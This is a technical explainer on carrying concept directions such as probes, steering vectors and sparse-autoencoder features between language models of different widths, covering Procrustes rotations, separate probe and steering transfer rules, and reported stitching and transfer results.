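# Transferring concept directions between neural networks of different sizes: Procrustes alignment, optimal transport and what each assumes

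## Concept directions and why they cannot be copied between models

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers as it computes its output. A concept direction is a vector in the space of those lists along which one concept varies, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. Researchers use these vectors as probes, to score how strongly a text shows the concept, or as steering vectors, which they add to the model's internal state to change what it writes. The same numbers don't represent the same concept in a model of another size or from another training run, so transferring a direction requires a map between the two models' spaces. The methods for finding that map come from linear algebra (rotations, least squares) and from optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one collection of items to another with the smallest total mismatch.

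### Hidden states, width and depth

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Layer i computes an update from it and adds the update back on:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

The vector hᵢ is the token's hidden state at that layer, and the running sum is the residual stream. Part of each update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of a sentence can depend on the whole sentence. Researchers also call hidden states activations and call the space they lie in activation space.

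A model's width is the number of coordinates in its hidden state, and its depth is the number of layers. Models in the same family can differ a lot in both. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, comes in four sizes. The smallest has a width of 768 and a depth of 12, and the largest, GPT-2 XL, has a width of 1,600 and a depth of 48.

### A direction from four sentences

The most common way to compute a concept direction is to record a model's hidden states at one layer, for texts that show the concept and texts that do not, and subtract the mean of the second group from the mean of the first, which gives v = μ₁ − μ₀. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that this difference of means is, up to scale, the vector that contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method, adds to the hidden state.

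Take an invented model of width 2 and four short reviews.

| Text | Sentiment | Hidden state h | Score v·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was a joy | positive | (4, 1) | 13 |
| I loved every minute | positive | (2, 3) | 9 |
| The film was a bore | negative | (1, 2) | 5 |
| I hated every minute | negative | (−1, 0) | −3 |

The positive reviews average (3, 2) and the negative ones (0, 1), so the difference is v = (3, 1). As a probe, v scores both positive reviews above both negative ones, and any threshold between 5 and 9 separates them. Adding a positive multiple of v to the model's hidden state can steer it toward positive sentiment.

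Turning "a bore" into "a joy" moves the hidden state by (3, −1), while turning "hated" into "loved" moves it by (3, 3), so the vector v is the average of two moves in different directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes linear separability from having a consistent direction. Classes are linearly separable if some linear classifier can tell them apart. A concept has a consistent direction if changing only that concept always moves the hidden state along the same fixed vector. Steering needs a consistent direction, which separability does not guarantee. A vector may therefore be an average of different directions before anyone tries to transfer it, and a weak result in the second model does not necessarily mean the map is bad. The fair comparison is with the native direction, the one computed in the target model itself.

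### Why the numbers do not carry over

Copying v from a source model into a target model fails on width, on coordinates and on layers.

The most obvious obstacle is that the models have different widths. A direction from the smallest GPT-2 has 768 entries and a hidden state of GPT-2 XL has 1,600, so the two can't be added. Padding the direction with 832 zeros would make the addition possible but not meaningful, because it assumes that each of the first 768 coordinates represents the same thing in both models.

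That assumption fails even between models of equal width, because the coordinates are largely arbitrary. Suppose the invented model ends in a single output, a positivity score u·h with u = (1, 2). Rotating its hidden layer by a quarter turn gives a second network, in which each hidden state (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Rotating the output weights in the same way, to u′ = (−2, 1), leaves every score unchanged.

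| Text | h | Rotated h′ | Output u·h | Output u′·h′ | Copied probe v·h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was a joy | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| I loved every minute | (2, 3) | (−3, 2) | 8 | 8 | −7 |
| The film was a bore | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| I hated every minute | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The two networks compute the same function, but the copied probe is useless in the second one because its readings average −3 for both positive and negative reviews. Steering with the copied vector is worse because it has the opposite effect. Adding v to the hidden state raises the output by u·v = 5 in the original network but lowers it by 5 in the rotated one. The rotated vector (−1, 3), which is perpendicular to v, raises the rotated network's output by 5.

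A transformer's residual stream can also be rotated without changing the model's output, because the layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices that can absorb the rotation, with some adjustment for the normalisation steps. The coordinates of trained models are not completely arbitrary, however. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that individual coordinates can have special significance, contrary to theoretical expectation. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update of each parameter separately. A follow-up post on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if a network's parameters are rotated, trained and rotated back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam gives a different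 one. Concept directions still cannot be copied between models, because a coordinate that is special in one model may not match the same-numbered coordinate in another.

Invertible linear maps other than rotations can also change a model's vectors without changing its output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider the last step of a language model, where the probability of a next word y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), with λ(x) the vector for the text and γ(y) the vector for the word. Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), for any invertible matrix A, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it does not determine the lengths and angles in that space. A method that allows only rotations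 between two models therefore assumes that lengths and angles match between them, which the objective alone does not guarantee.

It also matters where in the network one reads a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of queries and keys, the vectors whose inner product sets how much one token attends to another. In ordinary attention, one can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose. This leaves the model's function and residual stream unchanged, but it can change any angle between keys.

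The remaining obstacle is that models differ in depth. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48, with no established correspondence between them. Sadeghi and Becker fixed a relative depth of about 0.44 in advance, which meant layer 14 of 32 in two of their models and layer 21 of 48 in the third. The problem also arises within a single model. Yao and colleagues note that people often reuse a direction from one layer at another because the widths match, although the two layers need not share coordinates.

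### Paired inputs and the Gram matrix

Most ways of building the map start from paired inputs, meaning the same texts, words or images run through both models. The source model's hidden states form the rows of an n × d_S matrix X, and the target model's form the rows of an n × d_T matrix Y. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same input, and the map has to send the first to the second. The inputs need not relate to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps without concept labels on 12,800 neutral texts, made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut to its first half. Gromov-Wasserstein transport is the method that tries to work without pairs.

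The number of pairs affects how much a good linear fit shows. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues: if there are no more inputs than coordinates, and the rows of each matrix of hidden states are linearly independent, a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps cannot distinguish one set of hidden states from another. A perfect linear fit on a few hundred pairs, between models several thousand coordinates wide, is therefore almost no evidence that their hidden states are similar.

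Before fitting, one usually centres the data by subtracting the average row from each row. The hidden states of one model may lie far from the origin and those of another close to it, and centring removes that offset. It does not change the concept direction, which is a difference of two averages, so the offset cancels. In the four-sentence example the average is (1.5, 1.5), and the centred states are (2.5, −0.5), (0.5, 1.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, −1.5).

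The Gram matrix is the table of inner products between all pairs of points in one space, XXᵀ. For the centred example it looks like this:

| | joy | loved | bore | hated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 6.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| loved | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| bore | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hated | −5.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

This table has one row and one column per input, whatever the model's width, so a model with 768 coordinates and one with 1,600 give tables of the same size that one can compare cell by cell. A rotation R does not change the table, because RᵀR is the identity and so (XRᵀ)(XRᵀ)ᵀ = XRᵀRXᵀ = XXᵀ. The rotated network above therefore has the same Gram matrix as the original. A stretch along one axis would change it, so a linear map can relate two models exactly even when their Gram matrices differ.

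The methods also use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as M = USVᵀ. The columns within each of U and V are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and S is diagonal, with non-negative entries called singular values in decreasing order. The decomposition splits what the matrix does into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. For a centred matrix of hidden states, the columns of V are the directions in which the states spread most, and the singular values measure the spread. In the example, the singular values are about 3.74 and 2, and the leading direction is (3, 1) scaled to length 1, which is also the sentiment direction. In real models, topic, language and length also move the hidden state, so the direction of greatest spread may have little to do with the concept being studied.

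### When tokenizers disagree

A language model produces one hidden state per token, and its tokenizer determines where tokens begin and end. If one model's tokenizer keeps "unbelievable" whole and another's splits it into three tokens, the same sentence gives hidden states that differ in number and position, so they cannot be paired row by row.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare models that share a tokenizer, so that their common vocabulary supplies the pairs. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) do this in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, comparing models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The other way is to keep a single vector per text. This can be the hidden state at the last token, which can draw on all earlier tokens through attention, or the average or maximum of the hidden states over all tokens. Sadeghi and Becker,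 who work across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, use the last token. For truthfulness and sentiment, it separated the labels better than max pooling did in all three models. Keeping one vector per text provides less data, since a twenty-token sentence gives only one pair instead of the twenty it would give under a shared tokenizer.

### Two conjectures behind transfer

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park and colleagues found three readings of it in the literature: that the differences between "woman" and "man", "queen" and "king" and similar pairs all lie along one line; that a linear probe can measure the concept; and that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They defined the hypothesis formally using pairs that differ in only one concept, proved that their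 definitions connect to probing and steering, and found such directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2. For concepts in general, the hypothesis is still a conjecture, and it has known exceptions. Yao and colleagues cite work showing that models arrange days of the week and months in a circle, so no single direction is enough. The hypothesis also concerns only one model at a time. The closest result linking different models is a theorem that *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on large language models, describes as "all-or-none". Under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. A small model and a large one do not have the same output distribution, so the theorem gives some reason to try transfer between sizes but does not show that it will work.

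*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) conjectures that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, an image and its caption are projections of the same events, and a network that models either well enough ends up modelling the events. Huh, Cheung and colleagues expect scale to drive the convergence, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and a larger network is more likely to be able to learn the best one. They define convergence in terms of the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between datapoints' representations, and compare vision models with language models by pairing Wikipedia images with their captions. They grant that different senses capture different information (touch conveys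 shape but not colour), which may limit the convergence. Yao and colleagues object that the hypothesis cannot be called true or false until someone specifies which differences between representations count. If any invertible linear map is allowed, convergence on a small sample can be close to trivial, but if all distances have to agree, models with different widths, tokenizers and objectives generally cannot meet the standard.

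### What transfer would save

Without transfer, finding a concept direction in each new model requires labelled texts, a run of the model over them and, for any method more elaborate than a difference of means, training. A map fitted on unlabelled text can instead carry over a direction already found in another model, and the same map works for every other direction from that layer. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) suggest experimenting on small models, which takes less compute, and using the findings to steer a larger one.

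Transferring a single direction can take more work than computing it in the target model. Sadeghi and Becker computed their sentiment direction from 2,000 labelled reviews, but fitting the map between two models required running 12,800 texts through both. Anyone who already has the labels is better off computing the direction in the target model. Transfer makes more sense when many directions share one map, or when the labels depend on the model's own answers. To label data for a direction that marks questions a model cannot answer, Sadeghi and Becker had to collect six answers to each of 4,000 questions, or 24,000 answers per model. Transferring that direction would skip this step for the target model, but the direction would still reflect which questions the source model cannot answer, and the labels for their three models agreed only moderately.

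## How a fitted map carries a steering vector or a probe

Suppose someone has already fitted a map between two models, so that for any input the target model's hidden state is approximately

h_B = M h_A + b

where h_A is the source model's hidden state for the same input. The matrix M has one row per target coordinate and one column per source coordinate, and b is a fixed offset. This map converts hidden states, but a concept direction isn't a hidden state, and the right way to convert it depends on whether one wants to steer with it or use it as a probe.

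### Two transfer rules

A steering vector v displaces the source model's state from h_A to h_A + v. The map sends those two states to M h_A + b and M h_A + M v + b, which differ by M v because the offset b cancels. Transferring a steering vector therefore requires only the matrix M. Bello and colleagues use this method to carry steering vectors from small models to large ones.

A probe w is a function that takes a source state and returns the score w·h_A. In the target model only h_B is available, so one first has to estimate h_A from it, using a reverse map h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting gives

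w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The transpose of the reverse map therefore carries the probe w to Nᵀw. The constant w·c shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change how the texts rank, but any threshold has to move by the same amount.

The four invented reviews show that the two rules can give different results. Suppose the target model is a copy of the source model with the second coordinate multiplied by four. Then M is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, N is diagonal with entries 1 and ¼, and both offsets are zero. The steering rule maps the sentiment direction (3, 1) to (3, 4), while the probe rule maps it to (3, ¼).

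| Text | Source state | Target state | Score with (3, ¼) | Score with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was a joy | (4, 1) | (4, 4) | 13 | 28 |
| I loved every minute | (2, 3) | (2, 12) | 9 | 54 |
| The film was a bore | (1, 2) | (1, 8) | 5 | 35 |
| I hated every minute | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −3 | −3 |

The probe rule reproduces the source model's scores exactly. With the other vector, "a bore" scores higher than "a joy" because the stretch is applied to both the state and the vector, so the second coordinate counts sixteen times as much as it should.

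The right vector for steering is (3, 4). It equals the target model's own mean difference, since positive reviews average (3, 8) in that model and negative ones average (0, 4). Adding (3, ¼) instead would correspond to adding (3, 1/16) in the source model, which leaves out nearly all of the change in the second coordinate.

The rules coincide for a rotation between spaces of equal width. If M = R with RᵀR equal to the identity, the inverse of R is Rᵀ, so the reverse map is h_A = Rᵀ(h_B − b). Then N = Rᵀ and Nᵀw = Rw, which is also what the steering rule gives. Conversely, if M is invertible and N = M⁻¹, the rules agree on every vector only if M = (M⁻¹)ᵀ, which means MᵀM is the identity. If M combines a rotation with a uniform stretch, the two rules give vectors that differ in length but not in direction. For any other invertible M, they give different directions for at least some vectors.

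### Unequal widths and the strength of the push

A matrix from a space of width 768 to one of width 1,600 has no inverse, so the reverse map requires a separate fit to the same paired inputs. Whichever rule one uses to go from the small model to the large one, the transferred direction lies in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions and can't reproduce any part of a native direction outside it. Going from the large model to the small one, M sends at least 832 independent directions to zero, so any steering vector made up of those directions also becomes zero.

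When the models have different widths, the closest equivalent to a rotation is a matrix Q with orthonormal columns, which preserves the lengths of vectors from the narrower space and the angles between them. With Qᵀ as the reverse map, both rules again give Qw. But Qᵀ undoes Q only for states that came from the narrower model. When applied to an arbitrary state of the wider model, it discards 832 dimensions.

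Maps fitted separately in each direction are usually not inverses of each other, even between networks of equal width. With a single coordinate on each side, the least-squares slope from x to y is r·σ_y/σ_x, where r is the correlation and the σ's are the standard deviations. The slope from y to x is r·σ_x/σ_y, so the product of the two is r². At a correlation of 0.7, a displacement mapped forward and back shrinks to about half its size. An imperfect map therefore tends to shorten a steering vector, and the mapped vector's length is a poor guide to how strongly to steer.

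Hidden states also differ greatly in length between models. Sadeghi and Becker report lengths of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B at the layers they use. They rescale each transferred vector to a unit vector w and steer by adding a‖h‖w to the hidden state h, so the strength a is a fraction of the hidden state's length. Even with this scaling, the same strength did not have comparable effects across models. A strength of 0.1 disturbed Gemma's predictions on unrelated text about 100 times more than they wanted, so they used 0.01 instead. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a rotation to carry word-specific vectors between models of different widths. It also changes the step size for each receiving model, and the only other thing it changes is the readout.

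### Training both maps together

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used both rules on pairs of models from the same family. Model stitching means running the first layers of one model, converting the hidden state, and finishing the computation in the other model. They trained an "up" map from small to large and a "down" map from large to small at the same time, minimising

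‖up(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖down(h_B) − h_A‖² + α‖down(up(h_A)) − h_A‖² + α‖up(down(h_B)) − h_B‖²

where each term is an average over coordinates. The first two terms ask each map to predict the other model's state, and the last two penalise a round trip that doesn't return to its starting point. They set α to 1 after comparing several values. Because models in a family share a tokenizer, every token of ordinary web text supplied a pair.

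They then measured how well the stitched models predict the next token (lower loss is better).

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small | Small → large → small | Large → small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

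Starting a computation in the small model and finishing it in the large one never beat using the small model alone, and for Gemma it was much worse. Mapping the small model's states into the large space and back keeps the loss within 1% of the original. Mapping the large model's states into the small space and back raises the loss by between 1.4% for GPT-2 and 13% for Gemma. The three pairs show no clear trend with size, but this asymmetry would be expected if the large model's states hold information that doesn't fit in the small space.

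#### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has an encoder direction, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and a decoder direction, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction. The encoder direction is a probe and the decoder direction is a displacement, so transferring a feature requires both rules. Chen and colleagues convert the large model's state to the small model's space, apply the small model's autoencoder, and convert the result back. Because both maps are affine, these steps amount to a new autoencoder for the large model, with encoder directions Nᵀe and decoder directions M d. The constant that only shifted a probe's scores matters here because it also shifts the point at which a feature switches on.

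The transferred autoencoders were usable but poor. The share of variance they left unexplained rose from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma, partly because they were restricted to a subspace no wider than the small model. They worked much better as a starting point for further training. On the Pythia pair, reaching about 90% explained variance took 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used to fit the maps.

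#### Probes and steering vectors

Chen and colleagues tested probe transfer on the Pythia pair with eight yes-or-no classification tasks. A probe trained on the 70M model's hidden states and transferred to the 160M model without retraining was about as accurate as one trained directly on the 160M model. Probes built from a handful of sparse-autoencoder features transferred less reliably. They beat random features on most tasks but did badly on the code and language datasets until retrained in the 160M model.

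For steering they used the Gemma pair and tried to make each model answer English prompts in another language. The vector v is the difference between the mean activation on tokens in that language and on English tokens, rescaled to length 1. Instead of adding a fixed amount of v, they set each hidden state's component along v to the average level z̄ found in text in the target language:

h′ = h + (z̄ − h·v)v

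After transfer they rescaled the vector and measured z̄ again in the new model. Resetting the strength this way requires running some text in the target language through the target model, so the transfer still needs some concept data. The table gives the percentage of 163 prompts that the model answered in the intended language. The averages in the last row come from the 20 individual results.

| Language | 2B, native | 2B, from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, from 2B |
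|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of 20 languages | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The result depends far more on the language than on the direction of transfer. German loses almost nothing either way, while Greek drops from 87% to 4% when transferred from the smaller model to the larger one. Languages that are common in the web text used to fit the maps transferred better, which suggests that some of the failures come from too little Greek or Latvian in that text rather than from a real difference between the models. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the 9B model's own vector barely worked, but the one transferred from the 2B model worked. A native vector is therefore not always an upper limit, and the 9B averages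 make transfer look closer to native steering than it would if all the native vectors had worked.

Transferred vectors for formatting instructions did worse, especially from a smaller model to a larger one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the chat-template markers around the prompt. These markers never appear in the ordinary web text used to fit the maps.

#### Which features survive

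To find out which kinds of features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences so that the grammar and punctuation stayed the same but the content changed completely. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list is structural, and one for food is semantic. They then compared each feature's estimated contribution to predicting the next token before and after transfer.

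Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features either transferred well or hardly at all. This may be because a larger model uses its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings while its handling of grammar stays much the same. But structural features are also active more often, so they account for more of the variance in hidden states, and a map trained to minimise squared error will fit them better for that reason alone. The classification is also noisy, because the rewriting keeps words like "but", so a feature for that one word counts as structural.

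They also checked a few features with known functions in GPT-2. Two features associated with the model's confidence in its next word kept their characteristic properties after transfer. Another feature effectively switches off an attention head by making it attend to the start of the text. After transfer, it did the same to a head in the larger model, but it also had the opposite effect on another head.

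### Reading a concept and changing it

Chen and colleagues tested probes on Pythia and steering vectors on Gemma, so we can't tell from their results which of the two transfers better. Even before any transfer, the best probe for a concept is generally not the best steering vector for it.

A good probe needs the two classes to be far apart relative to the spread within each class. The mean difference Δμ ignores that spread. The Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, corrects for it, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. In the four-review example the within-class spread happens to be the same in every direction, so the two vectors coincide at (3, 1). In the stretched copy the variance of the second coordinate is sixteen times larger, and the discriminant becomes (3, ¼) while the mean difference becomes (3, 4). These are the same two vectors that the probe rule and the steering rule gave above.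 That is no accident, because for any invertible M

(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹MΔμ = (M⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ

so each rule delivers the vector one would have computed natively.

With real models there are fewer labelled texts than coordinates, so Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. A small λ gives nearly a discriminant, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They tried a range of λ values on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B for truthfulness and sentiment, and tested each direction both ways.

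Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. Steering is harder to compare, because almost any vector has a larger effect when added at greater strength. Every direction's effect is therefore measured at the strength that changes the model's next-word probabilities by the same small amount, calculated as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on 200 neutral sentences. For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

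The best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, and the mean differences only 0.60 to 0.89. But in all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered clearly better than either. Using the same texts for probing and steering removed most of that advantage. The most extreme case is Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness, which scores 0.60 as a probe, barely better than guessing, but still steers the model.

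### Transfer between three model families

Sadeghi and Becker then carried each kind of direction between all three models, which gives six ordered pairs and, with two concepts, twelve comparisons. They fitted the forward and reverse maps separately, by ridge regression on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the native steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

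The table gives these fractions along with the results of control experiments that applied each rule to the wrong kind of direction and also probed with a rotation. A value of 1 means the transferred direction works as well as a native one. A negative value means that a probe performs below chance or that a steering vector pushes in the wrong direction.

| Concept and pair | Probe, probe rule | Probe, steering rule | Probe, rotation | Steering, steering rule | Steering, probe rule |
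|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Truth, Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Truth, Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Truth, Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Truth, Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Truth, Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
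| Sentiment, Llama → Gemma | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment, Qwen → Llama | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sentiment, Qwen → Gemma | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment, Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment, Gemma → Qwen | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The evidence that probes transfer better is weaker than "11 of 12" implies. Before running the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a fraction of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak. By that standard, nine of the comparisons are inconclusive, mostly because the steering fraction fell between the two thresholds. Of the other three, only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma counts as shared for probing but not for steering, while the two sentiment transfers into Qwen count as shared for both. The twelve comparisons also reuse the same three models, so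 a quirk of one model affects many of them.

The two fractions also measure different things. AUROC can't go above 1, so when the native probe is already at 0.97, a transferred probe can lose a good deal of the separation between the classes but only a little AUROC. Transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of the separation itself, measured in units of the spread within each class, and this was still a larger fraction than steering kept in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps may account for some of the steering loss, since they explained 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment.

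Results for a third concept direction, which marks questions a model can't answer, support the same tendency. Transferred probes kept 89 to 96% of their above-chance performance, while transferred mean differences kept 30 to 79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers on questions the model had been answering wrongly and inconsistently.

There is much stronger evidence that steering vectors and probes each need their own rule. Steering vectors worked better with the steering rule than with the probe rule in all twelve comparisons, and probes transferred with the steering rule nearly stopped working whenever Gemma was the target. Gemma's mean difference contains a large component largely unrelated to either concept, and a probe transferred into Gemma with the steering rule picks up the same component.

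A transferred steering vector can also work without resembling the native one, so a low cosine between them doesn't show that the transfer failed. For sentiment, the vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference but still had about 70% of its effect. The choice of direction in the source model also matters. For sentiment, a direction partway between the probe and the mean difference transferred better than the mean difference in all six pairs, reaching 79 to 120% of the target's native effect. For truthfulness, it did better in only two of the six.

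The rotation gives a single vector for both steering and probing. As a probe, this vector did about as well as the probe rule's vector in ten of the twelve comparisons. It did clearly worse in the other two, which transferred sentiment into Gemma, scoring 0.57 from Llama and 0.76 from Qwen, compared with 0.86 and 0.91 for the probe rule. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotated vector, so their control does not show whether a rotation loses more than a free linear map in steering.

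## Orthogonal Procrustes: matching two spaces by a rotation

Steering vectors and probes transform the same way under a rotation, and the best rotation for a set of paired inputs can be computed with a single matrix decomposition, without tuning. Statisticians call finding this rotation the orthogonal Procrustes problem, after the bandit in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, credits the classical version to Schönemann (1966) and notes that it was first used in factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many test scores.

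### Deriving the best rotation

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the source and target models' hidden states for input i, and suppose for now that the target model is at least as wide as the source. The problem is to find the matrix Q with orthonormal columns (QᵀQ = I) and the offset b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Qxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖²

Whatever Q is, the best offset is b = ȳ − Qx̄, where x̄ and ȳ are the two models' average states. Using it amounts to subtracting each model's average from its states, so from here on xᵢ and yᵢ are the centred states, which form the rows of X and Y. Each term of the sum then expands to

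‖Qxᵢ − yᵢ‖² = ‖Qxᵢ‖² + ‖yᵢ‖² − 2 yᵢ·Qxᵢ

Because Q preserves lengths, ‖Qxᵢ‖² equals ‖xᵢ‖² for every allowed Q. Only the cross term −2yᵢ·Qxᵢ depends on Q, so minimising the squared error means maximising Σᵢ yᵢ·Qxᵢ.

This sum depends on the data only through the cross-product matrix C = YᵀX. Its entry in row j and column k multiplies target coordinate j by source coordinate k and adds up the products over all inputs. Write its singular value decomposition as C = USVᵀ, with uₖ and vₖ for the columns of U and V and sₖ for the singular values. Then

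Σᵢ yᵢ·Qxᵢ = tr(QᵀC) = Σₖ sₖ uₖ·(Qvₖ)

Both uₖ and Qvₖ have length 1, so their inner product is at most 1 and the whole sum is at most Σₖ sₖ. It reaches that maximum when Qvₖ = uₖ for every k, which gives

Q = UVᵀ

The formula is the decomposition of C with the singular values dropped. Each vₖ is a source direction, uₖ is the target direction that varies with it, and sₖ measures how strongly the two vary together. Because Q omits sₖ, it maps vₖ to uₖ at full length even when sₖ is tiny and the match is mostly noise. A map fitted by regression would shrink such a direction.

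The smallest possible error is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σₖ sₖ, where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. If one model's hidden states are longer than the other's, a scale factor c can correct for the difference. The best rotation stays the same, and the best factor is c = Σₖ sₖ / ‖X‖². Crosilla credits this extension to Schönemann and Carroll (1970). The scale factor affects how good the fit appears but hardly matters for the transferred concept direction, because anyone steering with that direction has to choose a strength in the target model anyway.

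### The condition for a perfect fit

An error of zero is possible exactly when the two centred Gram matrices are equal, XXᵀ = YYᵀ.

One half is already clear, because a matrix with orthonormal columns leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, just as a square rotation does.

For the other half, suppose the Gram matrices agree. For any weights a₁, …, aₙ, we send the source vector Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ to the target vector Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ. The squared length of the source vector is Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ, which depends only on the weights and the Gram matrix, so the target vector has the same length. The rule is also consistent. If two sets of weights produce the same source vector, their difference produces the zero vector, whose image also has length zero, so both sets produce the same target vector. The rule is therefore a linear map that preserves lengths, and hence angles, on the span of the source vectors. The data don't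 constrain the map outside that span, and it can be extended to a full Q if the target space has at least as many dimensions as the source.

With a scale factor, the condition becomes YYᵀ = c²XXᵀ. The method therefore assumes that every pair of inputs has the same inner product in both models, up to one overall scale. Because the data are centred, this is equivalent to assuming that all distances between inputs match up to scale. Two models can violate this assumption even if an invertible matrix converts one's states exactly into the other's.

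Real models only meet the condition approximately. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) proves that the Gram matrices alone determine how well the best rotation fits. With K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ, the smallest squared error is

tr K_X + tr K_Y − 2F

where F, the fidelity, is the trace of (K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½ and equals the sum of the singular values of C. One can therefore find out how good the best rotation is without computing the rotation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) derives upper and lower bounds on the error from the ordinary entry-by-entry distance between the two Gram matrices, so nearly equal Gram matrices guarantee a nearly perfect rotation.

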